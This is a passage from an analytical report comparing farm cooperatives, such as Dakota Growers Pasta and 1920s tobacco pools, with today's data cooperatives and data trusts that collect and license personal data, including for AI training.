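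The Saskatchewan Wheat Pool is harder to classify. In the early 1990s it handled about 60 percent of the grain in its province. Nearly half its members were close to retirement, and the Pool would need more than C$100 million to repay their capital. In 1996 it solved this by turning members' capital into shares that anyone could buy on the Toronto Stock Exchange, while farmers kept the votes. Lenders then became willing to lend it much more. The Pool spent C$270 million on new grain elevators and bought into hog farms, food processing and terminals in Poland and Mexico. Its long-term debt, in constant dollars, rose from C$97 million in 1996 to C$540 million in 1999. Seven years of losses followed, and the Pool's share of the province's grain fell to 33 percent by 2003. In 2005 it legally stopped being a cooperative.

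The older members' claims on their capital, a problem typical of cooperatives, pushed the Pool towards the stock market. Confident managers then overspent and the board did not restrain them, according to Murray Fulton and Kathy Larson, who interviewed the Pool's senior managers and elected officials for the book. The share price doubled from C$12 to C$24 by November 1997, during the overspending, and fell to 18 cents in 2003. So a market price, the usual remedy for the control problem, did not help until most of the damage was done. The Pool's timing was also unlucky, since Canada ended a long-standing subsidy on grain transport in 1995 and multinational companies entered the market.

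Tri Valley Growers shows how the influence and control problems can harm a cooperative. It paid tomato and olive growers more than their crops earned, and fruit growers less. Most fruit growers stayed because they had few other buyers. But these payments hid how badly tomatoes were doing, and the cooperative kept investing in tomato processing until it went bankrupt.

Diamond Walnut Growers had a clear horizon problem. The cooperative wanted to move into snack foods and asked members to leave more of their earnings in the business. Older growers resisted, and existing members also disliked paying for investments that would also benefit newcomers. Diamond Walnut converted, which gave older members access to their money but left some growers facing a single powerful buyer. Members of Pro-Fac, a fruit and vegetable cooperative, seem to have foreseen that danger and negotiated long-term contracts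 with the buyers they would depend on. FCStone sold its members help in managing price risk, and its conversion hurt them much less because other firms offered the same service.

Although the need for capital can push farmers away from cooperatives, forming one sometimes helps them raise it. When the investor-owners of a meat-processing plant planned to close it, the growers who supplied it formed a cooperative, West Liberty Foods, to keep it open. By taking on the risk themselves, the growers raised money from members and lenders that the plant would not otherwise have had.

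### Dakota Growers Pasta

Dakota Growers Pasta, another of the thirteen, adopted most of the remedies economists had recommended for Cook's problems and still converted. Durum, the wheat used for pasta, grows mainly in North Dakota, and until the 1990s its growers sold it as a raw commodity. In 1991 about 1,100 of them formed a cooperative to build their own mill and pasta factory in Carrington.

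Joining cost $125, plus $3.85 for each share, which was roughly the average historical price of a bushel of durum. Each share carried the right and the duty to deliver one bushel a year, and the cooperative sold only as many shares as its mill could handle. Members who could not deliver had to pay for wheat that the cooperative bought in their name. Members could sell their shares to other eligible growers at any price they agreed on, if the board approved the buyer. Each member still had one vote, however many shares they held. People called this design a "new generation" cooperative, and by the late 1990s more than 125 new organisations and many older ones were adopting parts of it.

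The rules dealt with several of Cook's problems. Nobody could share in the mill without paying for it. A farmer near retirement could sell to a younger one at a price that reflected future profits. Farmers could choose how much to invest. Since they all supplied the same crop, they also had less to quarrel about.

For some years the cooperative did very well, becoming the third-largest pasta maker in the United States. Members received an extra share for every two they held in 1997. In October 1998 the cooperative paid them a dollar for each bushel they had delivered, on top of the wheat price, and growers were buying its shares from one another for between $7.50 and $11.50.

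Then wet weather spread a fungal disease called scab through central North Dakota, and changes in federal farm policy made soybeans and corn more attractive. Many members could no longer deliver good durum, or no longer wanted to grow it. The cooperative came to buy most of its wheat, by one estimate 80 to 90 percent, from non-members. *Historical Retrospective on the Conversion and Multinationalization of Dakota Growers Pasta Company* (Gray, Stofferahn and Hipple, 2014) reports the account of William Patrie, one of the cooperative's organisers, that managers failed to record these purchases against members' accounts as the law required, which led to a tax bill of more than $7 million. The lawyers told the board to go back to buying members' grain or stop being a cooperative. In the year to July 2001 the business lost $1.8 million.

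The board recommended becoming an ordinary corporation. Members would be able to sell their shares to anyone, and the company could raise money from outsiders. One director said that the shares might trade at 22 times earnings, as a competitor's did. Opponents warned that outsiders could take control and that the company would then buy durum as cheaply as possible. The US Department of Agriculture offered to pay for a study of the likely results of each choice, but the board declined. In May 2002, 1,115 of the 1,155 members voted, and 83 percent chose to convert. Votes were then allocated in proportion to shares, which raised the directors' portion of the votes from 2.2 percent to 11.2 percent.

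In interviews over the following years, former members said that the market for their shares had not appeared, that the newsletters and quarterly reports had stopped, and that board members had become "closed-lipped". One recalled that the shares had once been worth about $14 and wished he had sold. Others still supported the decision and said that little had changed, since the same farmers owned the company and the same people ran it. Board members and managers refused to take part, so critics are probably over-represented. The interviews also took place before the company was sold, so they do not reflect the sale's financial effects.

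In 2007 Dakota Growers bought back 3.9 million shares at about $10 each, with money from two outside investors. Viterra, the successor to the Saskatchewan Wheat Pool, bought Dakota Growers for $240 million in 2010. That price included net debt or cash as well as shares, according to Baking Business' *Viterra to acquire Dakota Growers Pasta*. Shareholders received $18.28 a share, about seven times the original price after allowing for the extra shares issued in 1997. Those who sold in 2007 had received little more than half as much. The mining and trading group Glencore took over Viterra in 2012, and the cereal maker Post Holdings acquired the pasta business in 2014. The business still provides about 300 jobs, according to North Dakota Studies' *Dakota Growers Pasta*.

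Gray and colleagues count two losers. The first is the state, which had helped farmers buy their shares through cheap loans. The value it had helped create went to private owners. Jack Dalrymple, a founder and former chairman who later became governor, answered that the cooperative had repaid its loans. The second is future durum growers, who had no vote in 2002. A cooperative would have paid them the market price for their wheat plus its profits, which came to $1.70 a share in 2009.

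Opinions differ on whether the form of ownership was to blame. Boland and McKee think the cooperative may have required too much capital from farmers, given them too little chance to sell and exposed them to too much risk if their crop failed. But scab would have hurt any mill in the region, and the tax bill came from careless bookkeeping. The tradable shares solved the horizon problem by letting members profit from the company's future, but they also gave members who had stopped growing durum a reason to prefer a high share price to a high wheat price. By 2002 many members had become investors, which Borgen says economists wrongly assume cooperative members to be in general.

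### Do cooperatives survive less well than other firms?

Survival statistics suggest that cooperatives are less fragile than case studies of troubled ones make them look. Dow cites a 29 percent lower risk of closing for worker-run firms, a figure based on Burdín's Uruguayan data. *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?* (2013) explains that this estimate leaves out very small businesses and adjusts for the different taxes that worker-run and conventional firms pay. An earlier version by Burdín, which used social security records for every worker-run firm in the country, put the difference between 24 and 38 percent, depending on the method. A British review, *What do we know about worker co-operatives?*, also concluded that worker cooperatives survive at least as long as other businesses and have more stable employment.

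Quebec has figures for cooperatives of all kinds. The province's economic development ministry, MDEIE (2008), compared the share of new cooperatives still running after some years with the share of all new firms:

| Years after founding | Cooperatives still running | All Quebec firms still running |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.9% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 62.0% | 35.0% |
| 10 | 44.3% | 19.5% |

An update, CQCM's *Étude sur le taux de survie des coopératives 2022* (2022), found cooperatives formed between 2002 and 2015 as durable as before. CQCM is Quebec's cooperative federation and did the study at the ministry's request, so it is not a disinterested source. The larger problem is that these comparisons don't adjust for differences between cooperatives and other new firms in industry, founders and public support. The matched French study found about equal survival, and matching would probably shrink the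 gap in Quebec considerably too.

Some gloomier figures are misleading for similar reasons. A census cited in Olsen's *The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation* (2013) found only 223 worker cooperatives still operating in the United States, out of almost 2,000 created there. But the earliest of them predate industrial capitalism, and very few ordinary firms of that age are still trading either. Mergers can also reduce the number of cooperatives. The Netherlands had 750 dairy cooperatives in 1916 and five in 2015, but those five handled 86 percent of the market. In the United States, 134 farm cooperatives were at least 100 years old in 2014.

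So cooperative ownership does not seem to make a business more likely to close. The failures at Tri Valley and the Rice Growers Association look mostly like ordinary mismanagement, though weak boards and crop subsidies made them worse. Cooperative ownership matters more for conversion, which may not show up in survival figures at all. Dakota Growers never closed, and its factory went on making pasta under each new owner. Its members gave up ownership because they could not easily sell their individual stakes, their interests as growers and as savers had diverged, and a majority favored selling.

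### Which problems would a data cooperative inherit?

Free riding would probably be worse for a data cooperative than for a dairy. If the cooperative persuades a developer to pay more or to stop using certain records, the developer may well give everyone the same terms, including people who never joined. Dakota Growers could limit free riding by closing its membership because it needed only enough wheat to fill one mill, but a data cooperative that wants bargaining power needs as many members as it can get. Free riding by newcomers is easier to deal with. If the cooperative tracks who supplied which data, it can share each licence fee among the people whose data the licence covers, so someone who joins later gains nothing from earlier work.

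Data cooperatives avoid most of the usual horizon problem because members do not have to pay for a factory, but it may return when they decide how to sell their data. For example, a hypothetical cooperative of 1,000 translators might receive two offers for its archive. One developer offers €2 million now for permanent use, and another offers €400,000 a year for ten years. If the cooperative pays only current members, a translator who plans to retire in two years gets €2,000 from the first offer and €800 from the second. A colleague with ten working years left gets €2,000 or €4,000. The translator close to retirement would vote to sell permanent rights, and no later vote could reverse the sale. Continuing to pay people for their data after they leave would remove most of the conflict, but the cooperative would have to keep track of them.

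The portfolio problem mostly disappears, because members have little money at stake. Membership might even reduce their risk. If AI models take work away from translators, demand for the translations that train those models may also rise, so licence income could partly make up for lost fees. A durum farmer's shares didn't protect him in this way, because one crop disease hurt both his harvest and his mill.

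Members of a data cooperative are likely to find it harder to control their managers than farmers do. A dairy farmer sees his milk price every month and can ask a neighbour what another dairy pays. A data contributor has no going rate to compare with, cannot tell whether a developer has kept to the agreed uses, and may receive too little money to bother finding out. Managers could make bad deals for years before anyone noticed. The cases above suggest that a board able and willing to question managers matters more than a market price. At the North American Bison Cooperative, 20 percent of the members can demand an outside audit of management. Gray and colleagues recommend this rule to other cooperatives, and it would suit a data cooperative whose members are mostly passive.

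The severity of the influence problem depends on who joins. Milk can be measured by weight and fat content, but there is no agreed way to measure how much one person's records improve a model, so members could keep arguing about what each contribution is worth. A cooperative for a single profession would have less to argue about than one open to the general public. It could also pay everyone equally, much as law firms once shared profits by age, and accept that its most valuable contributors might leave.

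Success could undermine a data cooperative, as it did some farm cooperatives. Once a cooperative has established a price for, say, radiologists' case notes, a developer can offer individual radiologists the same price without deductions or meetings. To stay, members would have to remember that they would not get such offers without the cooperative. Delivery contracts can keep members from leaving for a time, and farm cooperatives learned to rely on them when bargaining in the 1920s.

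Conversion also threatens data cooperatives, although they may have less to sell than a pasta company. If members keep the rights to their data and can withdraw it, a buyer gets contracts, software and a list of people who may leave. If the cooperative owns the data, the buyer gets everything the members contributed, and perhaps information about their relatives. Arla's rule that departing members have no claim on its common fund gives individual farmers less to gain by breaking up the cooperative. A data cooperative could go further with a founding rule that no majority may sell the data.

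## What has happened to the data cooperatives and data trusts tried so far?

Data cooperatives are too few and too new to have survival figures like those for Quebec's cooperatives. *What makes and breaks Data Cooperatives?* (Petreski, Marjanovic and Cheong, 2025) describes existing research as mostly conceptual and itself covers six organisations. *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2025) describes organisations founded as data cooperatives as still largely in development. It was written for the Project Liberty Institute and the Decentralization Research Center, which both campaign for alternatives to the big technology companies. Founders and partners wrote its case studies, so it probably makes the field look healthier than it is.

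Data cooperatives are hard to count because people apply the name loosely. The "pioneers" in Public Seminar's *Data Cooperatives for Pandemic Times* include LBRY, a video-sharing network, and dOrg, a collective of software developers, though neither exists mainly to pool its members' data.

### Driver's Seat

Driver's Seat, founded in 2019, was an American cooperative of ride-hail and delivery drivers. Companies such as Uber know where passengers are and what every trip pays, while drivers see only their own trips. With drivers' permission, the cooperative's free app copied their trips and pay from the companies' apps and logged their hours and mileage. It showed drivers what they really earned and how that compared with other drivers' earnings.

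The cooperative planned to sell the pooled data to local and state governments and pay drivers a dividend out of any profit, according to DRK Foundation's *Driver’s Seat*. Hays Witt, a co-founder, told the Mozilla Foundation that cities "struggle to get the basic data they need" about gig work on their streets, which they could use to reduce congestion and plan parking.

Orchi reports in *Driver's Seat Puts Data — and Power — in Gig Workers' Hands* that the number of Driver's Seat users rose from 2,000 in September 2021 to more than 5,000 in December 2022. Drivers who used the app said their income had risen by 13 percent on average. Orchi worked for the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the cooperative, and she does not compare these drivers with drivers who didn't use the app. People who install an earnings tracker may already be trying harder than others to earn more.

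Drivers who used the app did not automatically become members, but they could choose to join, which entitled them to a share of profits and let them serve on the elected board. The Platform Co-op Directory listed ten members in March 2024. That count may be wrong, since the same entry lists the cooperative as operating for eight years, which doesn't fit a founding date of 2019. If the count is roughly right, only about one user in 500 was an owner.

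The Worker's Algorithm Observatory, a research project at Princeton University, has taken over the app from the cooperative. People who used it under the cooperative have to create new accounts, according to the Observatory's *WAO Driver's Seat*. The app remains free. The Observatory invites drivers to contribute to its research but does not mention a vote or a dividend.

The directory entry comes closest to explaining what went wrong, listing finding funding and competing for market share as the cooperative's challenges. InovaCoop's *Driver's Seat*, a Brazilian case sheet, adds the difficulty of selling the data to pay the drivers. The amount governments paid is not public, but a hypothetical example suggests why the money might have run short. If ten cities each paid $20,000 a year, the $200,000 would cover one or two engineers. If the cooperative had no costs at all, the same sum would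 give each of 5,000 drivers $40 a year.

Five years is not an unusually short life for a new business, judging by the Quebec figures. But Driver's Seat depended on outside backers throughout. Rockefeller made the first grant, and the Ford Foundation, Mozilla, the Omidyar Network and others supported it later.

Drivers' data has probably been more useful as evidence than as something to sell. Rideshare Drivers United, a Californian group, analysed 12,000 rides by 55 drivers and found they earned $6.20 an hour after expenses. In 2023 a Colorado union failed to get a ride-hailing transparency bill passed, and some organisers blamed the companies' lobbyists, who could cite internal data that the union could not check. The union then worked with researchers on FairFare, which *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability* (2024) describes as a tool for uncovering the commission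 that platforms take. The researchers first suggested a poster in each car asking passengers to enter what they had paid. Drivers rejected this because they could lose their accounts if a passenger complained, so FairFare uses a payroll-data service that can retrieve both the fare and the driver's pay.

A small sample is enough for this kind of work, whereas a city planning its roads needs data from many drivers in one place. But any resulting law helps every driver, including those who contributed nothing, so it gives members no particular reason to stay in the union.

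### MIDATA and Salus

MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative that stores mainly health data, has existed since at least 2016 and was still active in June 2026, according to OnlineInfo.ch's company listing *MIDATA Genossenschaft*. Anyone can open an account and use it to gather medical records, fitness tracker readings and other personal data. MIDATA encrypts each account and gives the key only to the account holder, who decides study by study whether researchers may see the data.

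A MIDATA account holder can also join the cooperative. Members vote at a general assembly on its articles, board and auditors (MIDATA's *Become a member*), and they elect an ethics board that reviews researchers' requests. Account holders who don't join can therefore contribute to research for years without a vote, just as drivers could use the Driver's Seat app without becoming owners.

According to the P2P Foundation, MIDATA's founders planned to fund the cooperative by charging organisations that use the data. The fees would cover administration, and the general assembly would decide where to invest the rest. The bylaws forbid dividends. MIDATA's *My Data* compares the arrangement to blood donation and argues that it works best without financial incentives.

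MIDATA's ban on dividends removes some of the problems that troubled farm cooperatives. Members close to retirement gain nothing from a quick sale, and members have no reason to argue about what their records are worth. The ban also makes MIDATA much like the ownerless nonprofits that Hansmann expects to find where contributors are scattered. But members have little reason to watch how much the cooperative charges, because none of the money reaches them.

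MIDATA reports prizes for SERO, a health app that runs on its platform, but not its fee income or how many members or accounts it has. ETH Zurich and Bern University of Applied Sciences developed MIDATA's software. MIDATA's survival shows that a data cooperative can last for a decade, but not whether research fees could support one without help from universities.

MIDATA may be able to offer researchers data that neither a hospital nor a fitness tracker company can offer on its own. Researchers could go to the hospital for a patient's records or to the tracker company for its readings. But *Ethical sharing of health data in online platforms* points out that MIDATA can link data that different organisations collected separately, and treats the individual as the only person entitled to authorise the link. The linked data is valuable to researchers only if enough patients agree to the same study.

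Salus, a health data cooperative in Spain, also lets its members control how others use their health data while opening it to research, according to Development Gateway's *Deep Dive on Data Cooperatives* (2023). Nicole and colleagues still counted it among the better-known examples in 2025. There are no public figures for its income or active membership, so it is hard to tell how much research it has supported.

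### Pools inside older organisations

The Credit Union Data Exchange did not have to recruit thousands of individuals, because credit unions already held their customers' records. The United States has about 4,500 credit unions, and most are too small to learn much from their own records or to afford a team of analysts. In 2023 the Filene Research Institute, the technology company Trellance and several credit unions set up the exchange to pool the credit unions' records after removing customers' names and other identifying details.

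Participating credit unions use the pooled data to compare their performance and study regional trends. The exchange can also sell access to investors, retailers and financial technology companies it has approved. The money covers running costs, and the credit unions share the rest. The exchange's board consists entirely of credit union executives.

Nicole and colleagues published an account of the exchange by Filene's head of research, which includes no revenue figures, number of participants or named buyer. The exchange does show one way around the founding costs that Dow thinks keep worker-run firms rare. Organisations with staff, money and a common interest paid to start it, and each could expect to benefit enough to justify paying.

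But the exchange is a cooperative of institutions. The people whose accounts make up the data vote, at most, for the board of their own credit union, and have no vote on which retailer may study their spending. Removing names protects them from some harms, but a retailer could still use the pooled data to decide which neighbourhoods to avoid, and residents there would have no say.

The Kerala Food Platform in southern India also relied on an older cooperative. The state government announced the platform in 2020, after severe floods, to help farmers who grow flood-resistant rice, and ran a pilot through a cooperative bank with more than 1,000 registered farmers. Farmers who enter their data receive an above-market price for their crops and can see combined figures from other growers. The bank and local self-help groups keep control of the data. A better price gives farmers a direct reason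 to take part, which a small share of future licence fees would not.

### Newer projects

The Mozilla Data Collective, launched in November 2025, is one of the few projects aimed directly at AI training. It grew partly out of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of speech recordings from more than half a million people. After the rise of generative AI, some contributors started asking who profited from recordings they had given away.

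*Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (Gillin, 2026) describes a marketplace where the people who create a dataset choose its terms. They may share it openly, require credit, allow only research, limit it to certain countries or ask for payment. This respects differences between communities better than a majority vote would, but the communities lose some bargaining power because a developer who dislikes one community's terms can turn to another's. There are no public figures for its sales or for contributors who earn money from it.

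Mehta, Dawande and Mookerjee argue in *Can data cooperatives sustain themselves?* that marketplaces of this general kind can compete effectively with data cooperatives, and that cooperatives are not indispensable. A contributor who wants a fair price and some control over how their data is used may get both from a well-run marketplace, without meetings or elections.

Two start-ups that Nicole and colleagues describe have gone further in designing a cooperative than in running one. User Cooperative is building a web browser that its users will own, with income from advertising and from search engines. It will divide each year's profit by activity:

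member's dividend = profit × (member's clicks ÷ all members' clicks)

The formula follows the cooperative principle of sharing by use, but it also rewards clicks made only to collect money, so the cooperative will have to watch for members who automate their clicking. If, to use invented figures, the browser earned a profit of $1 million from 500,000 members, someone with an average number of clicks would receive $2, while a program that clicked a thousand times as often would collect nearly $2,000. To prevent an early takeover, the founders have also postponed voting until there are 1.5 million members and $15 million in total revenue, so the browser will not be a cooperative in practice until then.

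TRANSFER began as a gallery for digital art and returned its collection to the artists when it decided to become a cooperative. Each artist keeps an archive on a storage drive in the studio, which also holds encrypted copies of other artists' work. The cooperative plans to take a commission on art sales and share it among members each year, and later to negotiate terms for AI training. Art collectors already pay for these files, so its income does not depend on demand from AI developers. Grants from several foundations, two of them connected with the data-storage network Filecoin, funded the project's early stages.

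The group calls itself the TRANSFER Data Trust, but it planned to create an actual trust only after two successful years.

### What became of the data trusts

The best-known plan for a data trust came from Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google that wanted to build a neighbourhood full of sensors on Toronto's waterfront. In 2018, after public criticism of the surveillance this would involve, it proposed that an independent civic data trust approve and oversee the collection of data in public places. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the whole project in May 2020, blaming the economic uncertainty of the pandemic, and the trust was never set up.

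The Toronto plan differed greatly from what Delacroix and Lawrence had in mind. Someone walking past a sensor could not have chosen among trusts or taken her data elsewhere. The trust would have decided which sensors were acceptable, more like a planning authority than a trustee exercising a particular person's rights. The trust was also proposed by the company whose conduct it was supposed to control, which gave residents a reason to doubt it.

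In 2019 the Open Data Institute finished three pilots with British government funding, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste, and parking and energy data in the London borough of Greenwich. Most of the data belonged to organisations, and the pilots mainly tested whether those organisations would share it on agreed terms. No pilot appointed trustees to hold individuals' rights, which fits the legal advice the institute received at the time.

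The Data Trusts Initiative, which Delacroix and Lawrence helped to lead, came closer to their proposal. It chose pilots for three groups: families in a Scottish study of children's health, residents of the English fishing town of Brixham, and patients of English family doctors. The patient pilot was especially well suited to a trust because many patients had refused to let the health service share their records centrally, and a trust might have let them support research on terms they could accept. The projects explored how such trusts might work, but no trustees are known to have exercised patients' or residents' data rights as a result.

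A trust for recordings of British choirs has a different advantage, in that it could control its collection from the start because the singers made the recordings for training AI models. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst assembled the collection with the arts organisation Serpentine. RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* reports that the partners have created a legal and governance framework to look after the recordings. One of the partners is the Centre for Data Futures at King's College London, which Delacroix directs.

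The framework is further along than most, but RadicalxChange reports no case in which trustees have refused a request or enforced a licence. It is also building an intermediary with the OpenMined Foundation that would let news publishers, or the bodies representing them, control who may train AI on their articles. News publishers are businesses with lawyers and their own archives, so success with them would be weaker evidence that this would work for ordinary people's data.

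No data trust is known to have reached the stage where trustees exercise people's data rights. The projects that have come closest are neither trusts nor cooperatives.

### Who may exercise another person's data rights?

James Farrar, a former Uber driver, works through the Worker Info Exchange in London and a drivers' union. He used drivers' data to win several influential court cases, according to WageIndicator's *Gig Economy Data*. The exchange asked drivers for permission to request copies of the data platforms held about them, and aimed to combine the data. This is very close to what Delacroix and Lawrence wanted trustees to do, except that the drivers kept their rights.

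The platforms often failed to comply with drivers' requests for their data, and drivers had little recourse. Each request also produced only one driver's records, in whatever form the company chose, but the exchange needed a large, consistent dataset.

European law lets a person appoint someone to act for them in this way. A solicitor or an organisation can send a company an access request if they can prove their authority, and a suitable non-profit can also go to court on someone's behalf. But people cannot give their data-protection rights away. The preamble to the EU's Data Governance Act states that these rights are personal and that people cannot waive them.

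A trustee of money owns it in law and can invest it without asking the beneficiary, whereas a trustee of data rights in the EU would be much more like an agent, whose authority the person can withdraw at any time. Consent is even harder to delegate, because the GDPR requires it to be specific and informed. A member could probably authorise her trust to pass on her consent to a particular cancer study. An instruction to agree to whatever the trustees think best over the next ten years would probably not be valid consent, so the trust would still have to send her the repeated requests it was meant to remove.

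The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, also regulates intermediaries. A business that arranges data sharing between people who hold data and people who want to use it must notify a national authority before it starts. It must provide the service through a separate legal entity, and it may not use the data for its own purposes or base its price on whether the customer buys its other services. An intermediary serving individuals must act in their best interest and advise them on proposed uses before they consent. The authority can fine an intermediary that breaks these rules or order it to stop.

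The Act treats data cooperatives as one type of intermediary. Their members must be the individuals, one-person businesses or small firms whose data is at stake. Their main aims must be to help members exercise their rights, discuss which data uses would suit them, and negotiate terms before they consent. The cooperative can therefore negotiate for its members, but each member still decides whether to accept the terms. A developer that wants data from 100,000 people could negotiate with one cooperative but would still need each person's consent.

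According to Open Future's *A closer look at data intermediaries and the risk of platformization*, the European Commission hoped that independent intermediaries would reduce Europe's dependence on the large tech platforms. Open Future sees a contradiction, because an intermediary between many suppliers and many buyers is itself a platform. The best-interest duty partly answers that objection, if regulators enforce it. The Act explains little about the cooperatives described so far, since MIDATA is Swiss and Driver's Seat was American.

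In November 2025 the Commission proposed merging the Act into a broader law, the Data Act, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would make registration voluntary, so that it worked like a quality mark, and would let an intermediary keep its data service separate from its other business without creating another company. That would save a small cooperative money. But contributors could more easily end up with an intermediary that had promised them nothing, and many would not know to look for the mark.

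The same package proposed letting companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, when someone abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Under that wording, a platform could argue that a driver who wants his records for a pay dispute, or to contribute to a shared pool, is abusing the right. This could hurt collective data bodies more than the simpler registration rules would help them, because access requests are one of the few ways members can get data that a platform doesn't want to share.

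### What the cases have in common

| Organisation | Source of income | Active members | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's Seat | Grants, investors, sales to governments | Over 5,000 app users in 2022; perhaps 10 members in 2024 | App now belongs to a Princeton research project |
| MIDATA | Fees from data users, by design; amounts unknown | No figure | Active in 2026 |
| Salus | No figure | No figure | Unclear |
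| Credit Union Data Exchange | Sales of access to pooled data, by design; amounts unknown | Credit unions only; no figure | Formed in 2023 |
| Kerala Food Platform | State-backed | Over 1,000 farmers registered with the partner bank | Piloted in one area |
| Mozilla Data Collective | No figure | No figure | Launched in November 2025 |
| User Cooperative | Voluntary contributions | No figure | Developing its browser in 2025 |
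| TRANSFER | Grants; commission on art sales planned | No figure | Planned to incorporate in 2025 |
| Toronto civic data trust | Never operated | None | Abandoned in 2020 |
| Open Data Institute pilots | British government | None; organisations took part | Finished in 2019 |
| Data Trusts Initiative pilots | Grants | No figure | No known use of members' rights |
| UK choirs' trust | No figure | No figure | Legal framework complete |

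None of these organisations has published how many members vote or contribute data in a typical year. The nearest substitutes are the numbers of users and registrations, but these can be very different from the number of members, as they were at Driver's Seat.

Most of the projects in the table started with outside money. Open Data Policy Lab's *Emerging Funding and Business Models for Data Commons* found a similar mix of grants, government partnerships, donations and membership schemes among more than 60 shared pools of data for public-interest AI. Grants are a sensible way to begin, but most cooperatives can also raise money from their members' trade, a source that data cooperatives lack. Arla can keep back a fraction of a cent on every kilogram of milk because it handles the milk and a customer pays for it. A data cooperative that gives its members a free app and has few buyers has little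 revenue to deduct from.

Demand looks weak, though the evidence is thin because sellers do not publish their sales. No organisation in the table has reported a sale to a major AI developer, and most offered nothing that such a developer obviously needs. For example, a developer of general-purpose models can do without records of taxi trips in Denver, even though the city finds them useful. Speech in languages that are scarce on the web is a better prospect, so the Mozilla Data Collective's first few years of sales are worth watching.

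The buyers that did exist often had another source. Uber, Lyft and the other gig companies together hold data on the trips that Driver's Seat recorded and many more, so a city that could legally demand that data would have had little reason to buy a sample from the cooperative. The choirs' recordings and TRANSFER's archives are the most exclusive collections in the table, but they are small, and nobody has yet tested what a developer would pay for either.

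Dependence on platforms especially hurt the drivers' projects. Driver's Seat could collect data only by connecting to the apps of companies whose interests conflicted with its own, and FairFare relies on an outside payroll service. MIDATA depends less on any one company because a patient's data comes from many places. Petreski and colleagues found similar causes in their six cases: funding, the cooperative's setting, what it offers its members, and dependence on large platforms. With so few cases, neither their study nor the table can show which cause matters most.

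Hansmann's theory favours a cooperative for a group like the drivers, who did similar work and wanted similar things. Driver's Seat still could not keep going, but its troubles were in raising money and finding customers rather than in members disagreeing, so its failure fits Dow's explanation better than it counts against Hansmann's. The credit unions' exchange and the Kerala platform could draw on organisations that already had members and staff. Work on drivers' data can now draw on Princeton and the Colorado union in the same way, though in Princeton's case the drivers appear to have lost their vote.

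## What did farmers need before they could bargain collectively?

None of the data cooperatives described so far has reported a sale to a major AI developer, so this section turns to American farming, which offers a great deal of evidence on how small suppliers bargain with large buyers. When crop prices collapsed after the First World War, hundreds of thousands of cotton and tobacco growers signed contracts to sell only through new marketing cooperatives, often called pools. The three large tobacco pools had all stopped taking in crops by 1928.

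### Sapiro's plan

Aaron Sapiro, a California lawyer, began promoting these pools to tobacco growers in 1921, according to *Cooperatives, Tobacco*, an encyclopedia entry. California fruit growers already had similar associations. Under his plan, the growers of one crop across a region would form a single cooperative to grade, store and sell it, so that sales could be spread over the year instead of all being made at harvest. Each member signed a contract, usually for five years, to deliver everything he grew. The cooperative would start only when growers of a large enough share of the crop had signed, so that nobody was bound to a pool too small to matter.

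Jones and Jesness (1927) explain in *Membership Relations of Cooperative Associations* that organisers wanted a contract no member could cancel because they expected some farmers' enthusiasm to fade. An earlier campaign among tobacco growers had relied on "night riders", who tried to force individual farmers to sell through pools, and it produced more violence than cooperation. Sapiro's contracts instead made members liable for damages if they sold outside the pool. A member of the pool for dark tobacco, a type sold mostly abroad, owed five cents for each pound he sold elsewhere.

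Tobacco growers had more reason than cotton growers to want a single seller. Cotton had organised markets with many buyers and published prices for each grade. A few companies bought most of the tobacco, and nobody published prices by grade, so a farmer had little way of knowing whether an offer was fair.

### Why the share of growers matters

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 growers each have 10 units of tobacco to sell, and that the price depends on how much reaches the market:

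price = 15 − 0.01 × quantity sold

If everyone sells everything, the price is 5 and each grower earns 50. If they all hold back a quarter of their crop, the price rises to 7.50 and each earns 56.25. But a grower who stays out while the other 99 hold back sells all 10 units at almost the same price and earns about 75.

The gain shrinks quickly when fewer growers join, because members must hold back enough of their crop to raise the price for everyone while outsiders sell all of theirs. The table shows the best outcome members can achieve.

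| Growers who join | Units each member sells | Price | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 56.25 | no outsiders |
| 75 | 8.33 | 6.25 | 52.08 | 62.50 |
| 60 | 9.17 | 5.50 | 50.42 | 55.00 |
| 50 or fewer | 10.00 | 5.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |

With 60 members, each member gains 0.42 and has to help run the pool, while each outsider gains 5 without doing anything. With 50 or fewer, members gain nothing by selling less, because they lose at least as much on the sales they give up as they earn from the higher price.

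The threshold of 50 depends on how easily buyers can replace the crop. Suppose they can easily switch to tobacco from another region, so that the price rises by only 0.005 for each unit held back (price = 10 − 0.005 × quantity). The growers still earn 50 each when they sell everything, but even a pool of all 100 growers can't earn more by holding back. A cooperative gains little from controlling a large share of the supply if its buyers have good substitutes.

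### The Burley pool from sign-up to collapse

Burley is a type of tobacco grown mainly in Kentucky and sold largely to American manufacturers. The 1920 crop sold for less than half the 1919 price per pound. Some growers proposed keeping their tobacco off the market and planting none in 1921, but the proposal failed. In March 1921 a meeting in Louisville approved a plan like Sapiro's. By mid-November, 55,617 growers in four states had signed contracts. They had grown an estimated 75 percent or more of the 1920 crop.

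In 1928 J. N. Kehoe, the pool's vice president, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the pool had eventually signed about 112,000 members and handled more than a billion pounds of tobacco in five years. According to *Agricultural Relief*, the printed record of the hearing, he also said that its orderly selling had raised the income of growers, members and non-members together, by over $100 million. Kehoe was asking Congress for help and gave no comparison to support the figure, so it is best read as an advocate's estimate. Members did believe that their pools had raised prices, at least for non-members. When Jones and Jesness interviewed members of three cotton and tobacco associations, 294 of the 316 who answered thought that their association had helped outsiders.

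The pool's share of growers fell from over 70 percent at the start to 50 percent at the end, according to Kehoe's testimony in *Agricultural Relief (Pt. 3)*. Resignations can't explain the fall, because the contract did not allow them and the number of contracts roughly doubled over the same period. Outsiders may have planted more, and later members may have had smaller farms. Side-selling probably played only a modest part, because Jones and Jesness found very few broken contracts in the Burley pool's first year and a slight increase each year after.

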